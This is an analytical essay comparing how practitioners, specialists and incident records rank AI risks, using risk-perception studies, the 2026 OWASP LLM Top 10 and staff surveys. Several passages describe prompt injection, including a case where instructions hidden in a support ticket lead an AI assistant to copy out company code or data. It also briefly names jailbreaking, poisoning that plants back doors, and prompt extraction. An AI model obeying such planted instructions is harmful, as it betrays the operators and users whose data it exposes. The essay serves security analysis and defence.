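# Why frontline practitioners and specialists rank AI risks differently

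## Practitioners, specialists and incident records as sources of risk rankings

A risk ranking orders hazards by how much attention they deserve. Companies, hospitals and governments use such rankings to decide what to fix first. Rankings of artificial intelligence (AI) risks come mainly from people who work with AI systems every day, people who study how those systems fail, and collections of reports about past failures. These rankings often differ. One example is prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) that practitioners again put it at the top of a well-known security list, although relatively few incidents have been recorded.

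A gap like this does not mean that anyone has made a mistake. Psychologists have compared risk rankings since the 1970s, mostly those of scientists and the public, and much of their dispute has been over whether the two groups were answering the same question.

### What each source can and cannot observe

A practitioner is someone who builds, runs, defends or uses AI systems as daily work, such as a security engineer, a nurse or a machine learning engineer. Practitioners know things that are rarely published, such as how many attacks a filter caught last week or which alarm everyone on a ward ignores. Their exposure to a hazard, meaning how often they meet it or its near misses at work, is high for everyday problems and close to zero for rare disasters. If a type of disaster hits one company in 200 each year, ten years at one company without seeing it is weak evidence about how likely it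 is.

A specialist is someone whose job is to study or assess the hazards of AI, such as an AI security researcher, a patient safety analyst or an AI safety researcher. Specialists can compare many organisations and provoke failures on purpose, including failures that no attacker has yet tried to cause. But they usually lack the figures needed to work out how often those failures happen in practice. A researcher who breaks a system in a test may have little idea how often anyone tries the same thing on a live system, or how often ordinary defences stop it.

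In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) review when expert judgements of safety risk deserve trust. They draw a distinction that fits the two groups fairly well. Some people forecast better because they have private information, which is data that outsiders lack. Others forecast better because they have domain knowledge, which means they understand the causes at work. A civil engineer, for example, knows how strong the materials are and also how to calculate whether the structure will stand. Rae and Alexander doubt that private information helps much with major accidents, since past cases are few and forecasters seldom learn whether they were right. They trust domain knowledge more, but only for well-understood, local mechanisms. Both advantages therefore shrink when a hazard has a short history and poorly understood causes, as do several of the AI hazards that people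 most want ranked.

Both groups can be swayed by salience, which is how readily a hazard comes to mind because it is recent, vivid or much discussed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how people judge an event likely when they can easily recall or imagine it. This often works because common events are easier to recall, but a film or a recent disaster can distort the judgment. Professional experience helps only partly. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience were nearly as poor as lay people at noticing which causes of a failed start the experimenters had left off a diagram.

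An incident record is a collection of reported failures or harms, such as a vulnerability database or a register of medical device reports. It does not depend on anyone's memory, and it can pool reports from thousands of sites. But an event enters the record only if somebody notices it, counts it as an incident and files it. In medicine, investigators have measured under-reporting, the share of real incidents that never enters a record. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' own systems for cases of harm to Medicare patients that it had already identified. Half were missing. In many cases staff had not regarded the event as harm, or said they did not normally log events of that kind, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

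The trade publication TechTarget puts the exact share of harmful events that hospitals failed to capture at 49 per cent for October 2018, against 86 per cent in the same office's 2012 report. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the share hospitals captured rose from 14 to 51 per cent. If true harm had stayed level, better reporting alone would have more than tripled recorded harm, and anyone reading the count as a measure of danger would have wrongly concluded that danger had risen.

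Incident records also depend on who files the reports. *Getting the whole story* (2021) linked five years of patient complaints at a large London hospital to the staff's own incident reports. It found 446 overlapping incidents, which made up 7.6 per cent of the complaints and only 0.6 per cent of the incident reports. In 60 per cent of the overlapping cases, patients described greater harm than staff did. The rate of under-reporting here clearly depends on the kind of event and on who is in a position to report it. Because the rate is not equal for every hazard, under-reporting can change the order of a ranking by count.

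Practitioners and specialists also overlap, most of all in security. The list that Infosecurity Magazine described comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The magazine called the people who ranked the risks practitioners, but in its own release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credited "hundreds of AI security experts" and counted security practitioners, AI developers and researchers among its more than 30,000 members. Many of the voters are surely both practitioners and specialists, since someone who defends a company's systems and also publishes attacks on them fits either definition. A survey that mixes the two roles will tend to understate any real difference between them.

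### Three hazards, three orders

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the harm is within a stated period. "Risk" can mean either or some combination, and people rarely say which they mean.

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers customers and can issue refunds. All the numbers below are invented.

| Hazard | Expected times per year | Cost each time | Expected harm per year |
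|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises a refund that company policy does not allow | 400 | $50 | $20,000 |
| The assistant leaks customer records | 0.5 (once in two years) | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| An attacker takes over the assistant and its payment access | 0.005 (once in 200 years) | $10 million | $50,000 |

Three colleagues can accept every figure in the table and still rank the risks differently. The first ranks them by frequency and puts false promises first, leaks second and takeover last. The second ranks them by severity, which reverses that order. The third multiplies frequency by the harm per incident to get the expected harm, and puts leaks first, takeover second and false promises last.

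Much of the field uses expected harm to compare risks. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson notes in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that risk-benefit analysis measures risks by their expectation values, and that this is the standard meaning of "risk" in several branches of risk research. He cites a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. The product is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, which the analyst behind the example put at about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. A reader may accept the arithmetic and still feel that 50,000 deaths at once deserve more than two per cent of the attention. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* partly supports that reader. It lists as myths the ideas that "risk" must have one well-defined meaning and that probability-weighted averages should settle how severe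 a risk is.

Expected harm is also hard to use in practice because it depends on a probability nobody knows. In the invented company, takeover ranks above leaks once its yearly probability passes 1.5 per cent, or about one in 67. The company's own record is unlikely to show whether the true figure is one in 200 or one in 50, because it will most likely contain no takeovers either way. The chance of five years without one is about 98 per cent at one in 200 and still about 90 per cent at one in 50. Five years of pooled records from a hundred similar companies would contain, on average, 2.5 takeovers at the lower probability and 10 at the higher. That difference is large enough to be useful, though if half of all takeovers went unreported, the figures would fall to about one and five. Someone therefore has to judge how likely the rarest and worst hazards are, and it matters a good deal who does.

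### The classic comparison: 30 activities and technologies

The best-known study of such judgements, *Rating the Risks*, predates the AI debate by decades. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups of Americans to rate 30 activities and technologies for the risk of death. The three lay groups were 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club (for business and professional people). The fourth group was 15 professional risk assessors. Each participant ranked the items, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scaled the others against it, so a score of 12 meant 20 per cent riskier than the least risky item.

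The groups agreed on a good deal. All three lay groups thought handguns and motorcycles dangerous, and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe. The two radiation technologies on the list divided them sharply (1 is the riskiest of the 30):

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The lay groups did not all agree, since the Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth. Still, the contrast with the experts was large, and it has lasted. *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the same pattern, in which most radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and more about medical X-rays.

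To find out what the ratings meant, Slovic and colleagues collected the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed those estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation). Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated risk as a synonym for annual deaths. The correlation was 0.62 for the League members, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the Active Club, so deaths influenced the lay groups' ratings, but something else did too.

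For nuclear power, most of the difference seems to have come from the thought of a catastrophe. When the researchers asked how many people would die if the next year were disastrous, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. These estimates are weaker evidence for the experts' view than they appear, because the government's later reviewers, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, were "certain" that the study's error bands were too narrow and could not say by how much.

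*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) gave the explanation that most later writers repeat. Two qualities of a hazard raise the public's ratings of its risk. One is dread, the feeling that people have no control over the hazard and that it could kill many at once. The other is unfamiliarity, when the hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, but X-rays did not, although they also expose people to radiation. In the 1979 data, ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities measured predicted the experts' scores. On this account, the public was ranking something broader than yearly deaths, rather than miscalculating them.

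### How good is the evidence that experts judge better?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or that they judge it more accurately. They reviewed the nine empirical studies behind the belief that experts see risk as it is and lay people see it through their feelings, a simpler lesson that many readers took from the work described above.

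Some of their objections concern who the experts were. Rae and Alexander point out that the 15 experts in the 1979 study included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. A lawyer who assesses risk for a living has no special knowledge of X-rays or mountain climbing. Later studies used better-defined experts but compared them with lay people who differed from them in other ways. In a Dutch study of the millennium bug (the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000), 93 per cent of the computer experts were men, compared with 63 per cent of the lay sample, and 88 per cent were highly educated, compared with 41 per cent. Sex and education both correlate with risk ratings regardless of what a person knows about computers.

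The most serious objection is about accuracy. Most of the nine studies did not measure it; they showed that experts and lay people gave different answers and left readers to assume that the experts were right. The 0.92 correlation is not a clear measure of accuracy either, because the researchers had not decided in advance that annual deaths would count as the correct answer. If the experts understood "risk" to mean annual deaths, the close match shows that they and the researchers shared a definition, but it is much weaker evidence that they could foresee harm better than a League member could. The experts may still be right, and Rowe and Wright did not claim that lay people judge equally well. They claimed that hardly anyone had tested whether experts judge risk more accurately.

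Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, went further and argued that nearly all the research on dread and novelty shared one misleading method, so its many replications added little support. Sjöberg also reported that experts mostly perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. The ratings alone don't show whether these experts know better or have grown complacent.

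A later study, *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004), met several of Rowe and Wright's demands. It compared 36 experienced Turkish helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school, though the trainees were about ten years younger. Each rated 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss or a birdstrike, from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each kind had occurred. The experienced pilots did modestly better, with an average correlation of 0.29 against −0.04 for the trainees.

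It was modest partly because the pilots were not ranking by frequency. They rated a lightning strike about as risky as a hydraulic failure (48.5 and 49.4), although hydraulic failures made up 7.4 per cent of past incidents and lightning strikes had never occurred. After Thomson and colleagues allowed for frequency, the pilots' ratings still rose with how likely they thought an incident was to injure or kill someone. Scoring them against frequency alone penalised them for weighing severity, the same problem as in the refund example, here with real data.

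The pilots are a better comparison for AI practitioners than the League of Women Voters is, because practitioners, like AI specialists, are professionals. Unfamiliarity with the technology is half of Slovic's explanation for the public's fears, but it is unlikely to explain why a security engineer and a security researcher disagree. Sjöberg's exception could well apply to practitioners, since they manage the systems they are rating, but that is an extrapolation from other industries. Practitioners may also lack an advantage the pilots had. After each accident, a committee investigated and sent its report to every unit, so pilots learned from crashes hundreds of miles away. A hospital or software company that uses AI can learn from failures elsewhere only if somebody reports them.

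## Security: the OWASP list of 2026, where the vote and the incident data disagreed

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications ranks the most serious security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. The first edition dates from 2023, according to the OECD's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The third came out in early August 2026. The list treats the model as one component of an application. Since December 2025, OWASP has had a separate list for agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but the two lists overlap a good deal.

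The earlier editions were based on judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first ranked them. For the 2026 edition, the project had enough incident data to compare with the vote, and the vote and the data differed widely on two of the ten risks.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

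Hundreds of people, probably a mix of practitioners and specialists, voted on which risks matter most. Neither Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) nor the summary by OWASP (2026) gives the exact number of voters, their jobs or the wording of the ballot, so a reader cannot separate the practitioners' votes from the specialists'.

The project also collected 7,714 incident records. According to ReversingLabs, they came from public databases of software vulnerabilities and a database of harms involving AI. The project built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories. They could sort 6,639 of them, or 86 per cent. The other 1,075 contained too little detail.

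OWASP combined the vote with the incident data, giving the vote about three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project leaders chose this split because they saw the list as a consensus product and thought a single noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgement. They expected a quarter of the weight to be enough to move an entry by "a tier" where the vote and the data differed widely, but not enough to rewrite the list.

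Much of the detailed commentary on the method comes from companies that sell security products, including Invicti, ReversingLabs and Mend.io. They agree on the main figures, which are more trustworthy than their advice on what to buy or do next.

| Risk (2026 name) | In plain words | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text, or an instruction hidden in an image or sound file, makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
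| Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and does damage with them | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside turns out to be unsafe | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shape the model, for instance to plant a back door | 4 | 5 |
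| Unbounded consumption | Heavy or malicious use runs up huge computing bills or knocks out the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | The model gives a false answer that a person or a program believes and acts on | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | Someone extracts the instructions and background material that the model receives out of the user's sight | 7 | 8 |
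| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the document store that the model searches let data leak between customers or let false material in | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it, and may run it as code | 5 | 10 |

A risk can fall in the ranking without having shrunk. Improper output handling fell furthest, although OWASP widened its definition in the same edition. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because other risks had become more urgent.

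The vote closely matched the incident data on two of the top three risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure, and a sponsor of the project named excessive agency as the clearest match. According to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, unbounded consumption rose four places because practitioners gave it more weight. The two large disagreements run in opposite directions.

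### Prompt injection and the defence effect

Voters put prompt injection first. Had OWASP ranked by incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten.

The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column on the list by the Japanese technology firm NTTデータ先端技術, quotes one of OWASP's examples, in which an attacker writes instructions into a support ticket or a bug report. When an employee's AI assistant reads the text, it follows those instructions using its own access rights, and may copy out company code or database contents that the attacker could not have copied directly.

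Wilson recalled that the project at first thought prompt injection was comparable to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so each countermeasure makes prompt injection less likely without ruling it out.

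OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls the defence effect. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known attack specific to language models, and experienced teams devote a lot of resources to stopping it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The count therefore understates the danger, and it would rise if those teams stopped defending against injection.

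This reasoning is sound. Few people in a well-vaccinated country catch measles, but that is a poor reason to stop vaccinating. The vote may measure how dangerous prompt injection would be without defences, and the count may measure how much harm still gets past them. A company needs the first figure to decide whether to keep its existing protections. When deciding where to spend its next $100,000, it is better served by the second, together with an estimate of how much further the money would reduce that harm.

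OWASP says defences keep prompt injection out of the incident databases, but in the same document it advises developers to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson says attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. These claims are consistent only if much of the defence lies outside the model. For example, if an attacker fools an assistant that can read only one customer's record, the injection has worked but has done little that anyone would report. If the defence does work this way, the low count is reassuring only for companies that restrict what their models can reach.

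A low incident count could mean that defences against prompt injection are strong, as OWASP's account holds, or that prompt injection is uncommon. A high count would have supported the vote without any such explanation. We would therefore need evidence other than the count to tell whether the defence effect is real.

### Other explanations for a low count

A case appears in OWASP's figures as prompt injection only if someone tried the attack, it succeeded, a public database recorded it, and the classifiers filed it under that heading. The invented figures below show how different situations can produce the same count.

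| Situation | Attempts | Successes | Cases in a public database | Cases filed as prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Few attackers | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Little reporting | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Cases filed under other risks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |

Only the situation with few attackers gives a reason to move prompt injection down the list. The other three support the voters' ranking, but they have very different consequences for a security team. Invicti says low incident counts mean the defences are working, which is true in the situation with strong defences. But if companies rarely report successful attacks, or if the classifiers file them elsewhere, there are 1,000 successful attacks instead of 100, and a team reassured by the low count would be badly wrong.

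Attacks may well be underreported, because vulnerability databases list flaws in products so that customers can find out what to patch. If a researcher discovers how to inject instructions into a popular coding assistant, the flaw may well get an entry even if no criminal ever uses it. If a criminal does the same to one bank's private chatbot, there is probably no entry, since no other customer has anything to patch. The databases don't cover every product flaw either. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) criticised a news report that SQL injection flaws had surged to a three-year high. The figures came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which takes its data from a list called CVE, and the people who run CVE openly say that it omits some of the flaws researchers disclose. CVE's rules may have changed since then, but counting flaws is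 still different from counting attacks.

That difference also weakens the defence effect. A company that blocks attacks reduces the number that succeed, but it does not stop researchers from finding flaws in the products it uses. A famous type of flaw should attract more researchers and so more entries. OWASP explained a change in the 2013 edition of its list for web applications this way. It said in the notes that flaws in login systems had become more common in its data, probably because people were looking harder for them and not because there were more of them. Prompt injection gets plenty of both searching, which can raise the count, and blocking, which can lower it, and data would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

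How cases are sorted may matter even more. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide on a Taiwanese technology site, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds four risks that make an attack worse, including excessive agency, and the centre holds the final harms. On this view, the entries are often stages of one event. In the support ticket example, the attacker gets in by prompt injection, excessive agency gives the assistant access to the database, and the result is sensitive information disclosure. If the case could have only one label, any of the three would be defensible.

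Incident reports tend to describe what the victim noticed, which is usually the leak. If the classifiers followed the reports, they would have counted many prompt injections under other entries. That may explain why sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, where such cases would end up, both ranked high in the incident data. This is only a suspicion, because the published descriptions of the classifiers omit their error rates and whether one case could have several labels.

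The classifiers also could not sort 1,075 records, more than the average category contains. For prompt injection to miss the top ten, OWASP must have sorted the incidents into at least eleven categories. With one label per case, those categories average at most about 600 cases each. Reports of prompt injection may be especially short on detail, because a victim might not know how the attacker got in. If so, some of the missing prompt injection cases are among the unsorted records.

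### What evidence would settle it

Logs of attempted attacks would help distinguish strong defences from a shortage of attackers. In the invented figures, one situation has a hundred times as many attempts as the other. Companies that run AI systems have such logs, but the logs include only detected attempts.

Red-team tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, would show how often attacks succeed. They would be most useful if they ran the same attacks with the defences on and with them off. Defences that cut the success rate from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent could easily explain a low incident count, but if they cut it only to 8 per cent, something else would have to explain the count. The tests should count a success only when the attacker gets something of value, because otherwise they would not measure the benefit of restricting what the model can reach.

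If the defence effect is real, companies that spend little on protection should suffer more successful injections than similar companies that spend a lot. If both groups suffered equally few, and attackers were trying equally hard against both, the spending could hardly explain the low numbers.

Checking the classifiers would take less work. Several people could read a random sample of a few hundred cases and label each one twice, once by how the attacker got in and once by what harm followed. Anyone could try this without OWASP's files, because emmanuelgjr's public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, already matches incidents to the entries of the 2025 list. If counting by cause moved prompt injection from twelfth place to third, the method of labelling would explain most of the gap between the vote and the incident data, and OWASP would not need the defence effect to explain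 it.

### Misinformation: low in the vote, high in the record

For misinformation, voters gave a low rank and the incidents a high one. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list.

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, a Japanese translation of the entry in the previous edition, gives examples of misinformation, none of which requires an attacker. Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong information, and the airline ended up in a legal dispute. ChatGPT invented court cases, which caused trouble in real proceedings. Models also recommend code libraries that are unsafe or do not exist.

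The project leaders think voters underestimated misinformation. They argue that companies increasingly connect models to other software, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. Invicti imagines an assistant that reviews a company's code and reports a critical flaw that does not exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. An assistant with permission to change live systems could do much more damage. Invicti thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used models in the past, when a wrong answer mostly stayed in the chat window.

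Mend.io offers the related explanation that practitioners think in terms of attackers. Security work has always been mostly about people who want to break in, so injection, leaks and poisoning come readily to mind and a model that is simply wrong does not. Slovic and colleagues described this kind of salience, although here it would come from professional training instead of news or films.

A third possibility is that the voters made no mistake, but ranked false answers low because OWASP's list is about security. Many engineers would call a chatbot's false answer a quality problem for the product team. Such an engineer could know how common false answers are and still rank them near the bottom. For example, a lawyer who files court cases invented by a public chatbot has misused the chatbot, but the misuse doesn't involve any system that security staff at other companies protect.

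OWASP could easily test whether voters underestimated misinformation by asking them to estimate how many misinformation incidents a typical company has in a year and how much each one costs, and whether preventing them is part of their job. The project leaders would be right if voters guessed five incidents a year when there were 200 in the logs. But if voters got the frequency roughly right and said that prevention was someone else's job, they had not underestimated the risk.

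Vulnerability databases are unlikely to include false answers, since there is often no specific flaw to patch, so many of the misinformation cases probably came from the AI-harm database. If so, that database's share of the 6,639 cases strongly affected how high misinformation ranked, and a different mix of databases might have produced a different order. False answers are also easier to notice than successful injections. A customer who receives a false answer has it in writing, and a judge who finds an invented case will say so in public, but an injection may leave no trace that the victim understands.

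The incident data mainly measure frequency. Mend.io writes that the record shows the most expensive failures are those without an attacker, but the figures that OWASP's commentators report are counts of incidents, not costs. In the earlier example of the refund assistant, false promises ranked first by frequency and last by expected harm. Misinformation could be similar, in which case voters who had severity in mind might have been right to rank it low, even if they had known the exact counts.

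The published evidence makes it plausible that voters underrated misinformation, but does not establish it. Mend.io attributes misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh to the incident data, but this compares the final lists of two years, and the vote may also have changed. Measuring the data's effect requires comparing misinformation's place in the 2026 vote with its place in the 2026 list, and the commentators describe its place in the vote only as "near the bottom".

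### Why an average of ranks would not keep prompt injection first

The weights alone do not explain how prompt injection stayed at the top. The obvious way to combine two rankings is to take a weighted average of the ranks:

combined rank = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank on incidents

Suppose that prompt injection, first in the vote, came twelfth on incidents. Its combined rank would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. An entry that came second on both lists would get 2.0, which is better. Sensitive information disclosure was probably such an entry, because it finished second and Invicti says that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. Even at eleventh on incidents, the best place outside the top ten, prompt injection would have had 3.5. At twelfth, it would stay ahead of an entry second on both lists only if incidents had less than one eleventh of the weight, or about 9 per cent, and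 OWASP gave them 25 per cent.

So OWASP either used another formula or made an exception. Invicti and ReversingLabs report the weights but no formula. One plausible formula averages scores instead of ranks, because scores keep the distance between entries. Ranks discard it, so a candidate who wins an election by a single vote comes first, just like one who wins by 40 points. The scores (from 0 to 100) and ranks in the next table are invented.

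| | Vote score (rank) | Incident score (rank) | Average of ranks | Average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 (1) | 8 (12) | 3.75 | 77.0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 (2) | 60 (2) | 2.0 | 67.5 |
| Excessive agency | 64 (3) | 56 (3) | 3.0 | 62.0 |
| Misinformation | 25 (9) | 70 (1) | 7.0 | 36.25 |

Both averages use the same weights, three quarters and one quarter. Prompt injection drops to third in the average of ranks, where lower is better, but stays comfortably first in the average of scores, where higher is better.

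Prompt injection stays first because the vote counts three times as much as the incidents. It outranks a rival as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. It leads sensitive information disclosure by 30 points in the vote and trails it by 52 on incidents, so it needed a lead of only about 17. If sensitive information disclosure had scored 85 in the vote, the lead would have been 15 points. Sensitive information disclosure would then have taken first place with a total of 78.75, even though neither entry's rank in the vote would have changed.

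The claim that misinformation had the widest gap between vote and incidents is slight evidence that OWASP worked with scores rather than ranks. If prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents, its gap was at least ten places. For misinformation to have a wider gap in ranks, voters would have had to put it twelfth or lower. Its combined rank would then be at least 9.25, which makes seventh place hard to reach. The claim makes more sense if the gap was measured in scores, though it may just be loosely worded.

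Alternatively, the project leaders may have kept prompt injection first by judgement. Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason the entry holds its place despite the data, which sounds like a decision made after seeing the numbers. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the balance of the weights determines every final rank. If so, the defence effect explains the low count but did not influence the ranking. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the method, because a formula treats every entry alike, whereas an exception for well-defended risks needs some test of which risks qualify. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of personal data, for example, yet many still appear in the record.

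### How OWASP's list for web applications uses data

OWASP's older and better-known Top 10, for web applications, combines data and opinion differently. The 2021 edition took eight of its ten categories from test data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. In January 2024, Glas announced in *The OWASP Top Ten* (2024) that the project would collect data for the next edition by the same process. That edition became the 2025 list, which again promoted two categories based on the survey.

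Security companies test their clients' applications and send OWASP figures on the flaws they find. Testers can find a flaw whether or not anyone has tried to exploit it, so these figures depend much less than incident reports do on how many attacks took place or how many victims came forward. This difference is relevant to the defence effect.

A risk does fall in OWASP's rankings when developers remove the flaw behind it. Injection, a category that includes SQL injection, dropped from first to third in the 2021 web list. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive* (2021) adds that most of the injection flaws its author still sees are less damaging than those of the past. OWASP moved that category down after years of work against it, but in 2026 kept prompt injection at the top partly because of the work against it. These decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because an application that keeps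 commands and user text apart has removed the flaw permanently. Nobody can yet do that for a language model, so its protection depends on continued work.

Test data have their own gaps. For the 2017 web list, one of its managers recalls on Contrast Security's blog, the project asked companies how often they had found 35 specific types of flaw, so the data could not reveal any other type, however common. In *OWASP Top 10 Lists Are Art Not Science*, Miessler, who also leads an OWASP project, calls the data that companies submit highly skewed, because each company specialises in certain flaws, trains its testers to look for them and reports in its own format. The places on the list filled by survey partly remedy these gaps, because practitioners can name a new danger before anyone has written a reliable test for it.

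Under this system, either source alone could have put a risk on the LLM list, so prompt injection would have entered through the survey and misinformation through the data. OWASP would still have had to rank the ten entries, which would have required some way to compare a danger that practitioners feared with one that appeared in the incident reports.

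## Security: what staff surveys put first and what AI security specialists put first

OWASP's voters ranked the dangers of one type of software. Most surveys of security staff ask a broader question, such as which AI risks worry them most at work, and prompt injection can rank much lower in the answers. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books and courses, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026, and only 11 per cent named prompt injection among their concerns.

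### What O'Reilly's respondents worried about

Loukides (2026) analysed the answers for O'Reilly in *The State of AI Security*, and Markovic (2026) reported the main figures in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*. Company data leaking through commercial AI tools and staff trusting unchecked AI output tied for first place, at 49 per cent each. About a quarter of respondents named phishing messages written by AI, and 11 per cent named prompt injection. Respondents could evidently choose several answers, since these shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

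In a random sample of 209, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the 49 per cent figure and about four for the 11 per cent figure. The gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but the result may hold only for the kind of people who answer O'Reilly's surveys. The first question in O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which appears to be the same questionnaire, is whether cybersecurity is part of the respondent's job, so a full-time security researcher and a programmer who sometimes patches servers could both answer yes.

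Loukides considers 11 per cent too low, and cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 per cent of résumés. At that rate, a company with 10,000 applicants would receive about 100 such résumés, so ordinary people do try the attack. But the usual damage is probably that a weak candidate gets an interview. Someone who knew this could still reasonably worry more about a leaked customer list.

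AI-written phishing was the attack respondents encountered most, with 55 per cent meeting it in the past year, yet it worried only half as many of them as leaks did. Loukides suspects that they are used to it, because employees receive phishing training and filters catch many of the messages.

O'Reilly's respondents may have ranked phishing low because teams already stop most of it. OWASP, by contrast, cited the effect of strong defences as a reason to keep prompt injection first.

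### How the answer options change the order

Other surveys produce quite different rankings. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports the answers of 536 security and IT staff surveyed by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (SC Media, 2026) summarises a survey by the antivirus company Bitdefender of over 1,200 IT and security professionals. Two more sets of figures come from *The Attack Surface* and *AI Security Threats Surge*, on the websites of the security companies Darktrace and Kiteworks respectively. The table shows the share of respondents who named each hazard as a concern. A dash means the published summary gives no figure.

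| Survey | Leaks of company data | AI-written phishing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | 49% | about 25% | 11% |
| SANS | 36% | 66% | – |
| Bitdefender | 53.5% | – | – |
| Darktrace | 61% | – | – |
| Survey described by Kiteworks | – | – | 76% |

Prompt injection was cited by 11 per cent of respondents in one survey and 76 per cent in another. The other options Kiteworks mentions from the second survey are vulnerable code and jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules), which are both technical flaws in AI software. If the rest of the list was similar, respondents who worried most about colleagues pasting contracts into a chatbot could not say so.

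SANS and O'Reilly also disagree on whether leaks or phishing come first, though the two SANS percentages may come from separate questions, so the difference is only suggestive. SANS's figure for phishing fell from 83 per cent a year earlier. Bromiley explains the fall much as Loukides explains O'Reilly's low figure, by arguing that people who deal with AI phishing every week answer a question about worry differently from people who are still expecting it.

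Darktrace offered eight options, none of which was prompt injection. Exposure of sensitive data came first, while "shadow AI", which is staff using AI tools without their employer's approval, came last at 19 per cent. Shadow AI is one of the main ways sensitive data is exposed, so respondents apparently preferred to name the harm rather than a route to it. Specialists often name routes, which may explain part of their disagreement with staff.

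When Bitdefender asked respondents which part of their own systems concerned them most, 45 per cent chose internal AI systems and language models, and 44 per cent chose cloud services. When it asked about threats driven by AI, 55.9 per cent chose malware that rewrites itself to escape detection, and 53.5 per cent chose leaks into public chatbots. Gaps of one or two points could easily be chance in a sample of this size, so a headline naming malware as the top concern would have little more support than one naming leaks.

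### Worry and readiness

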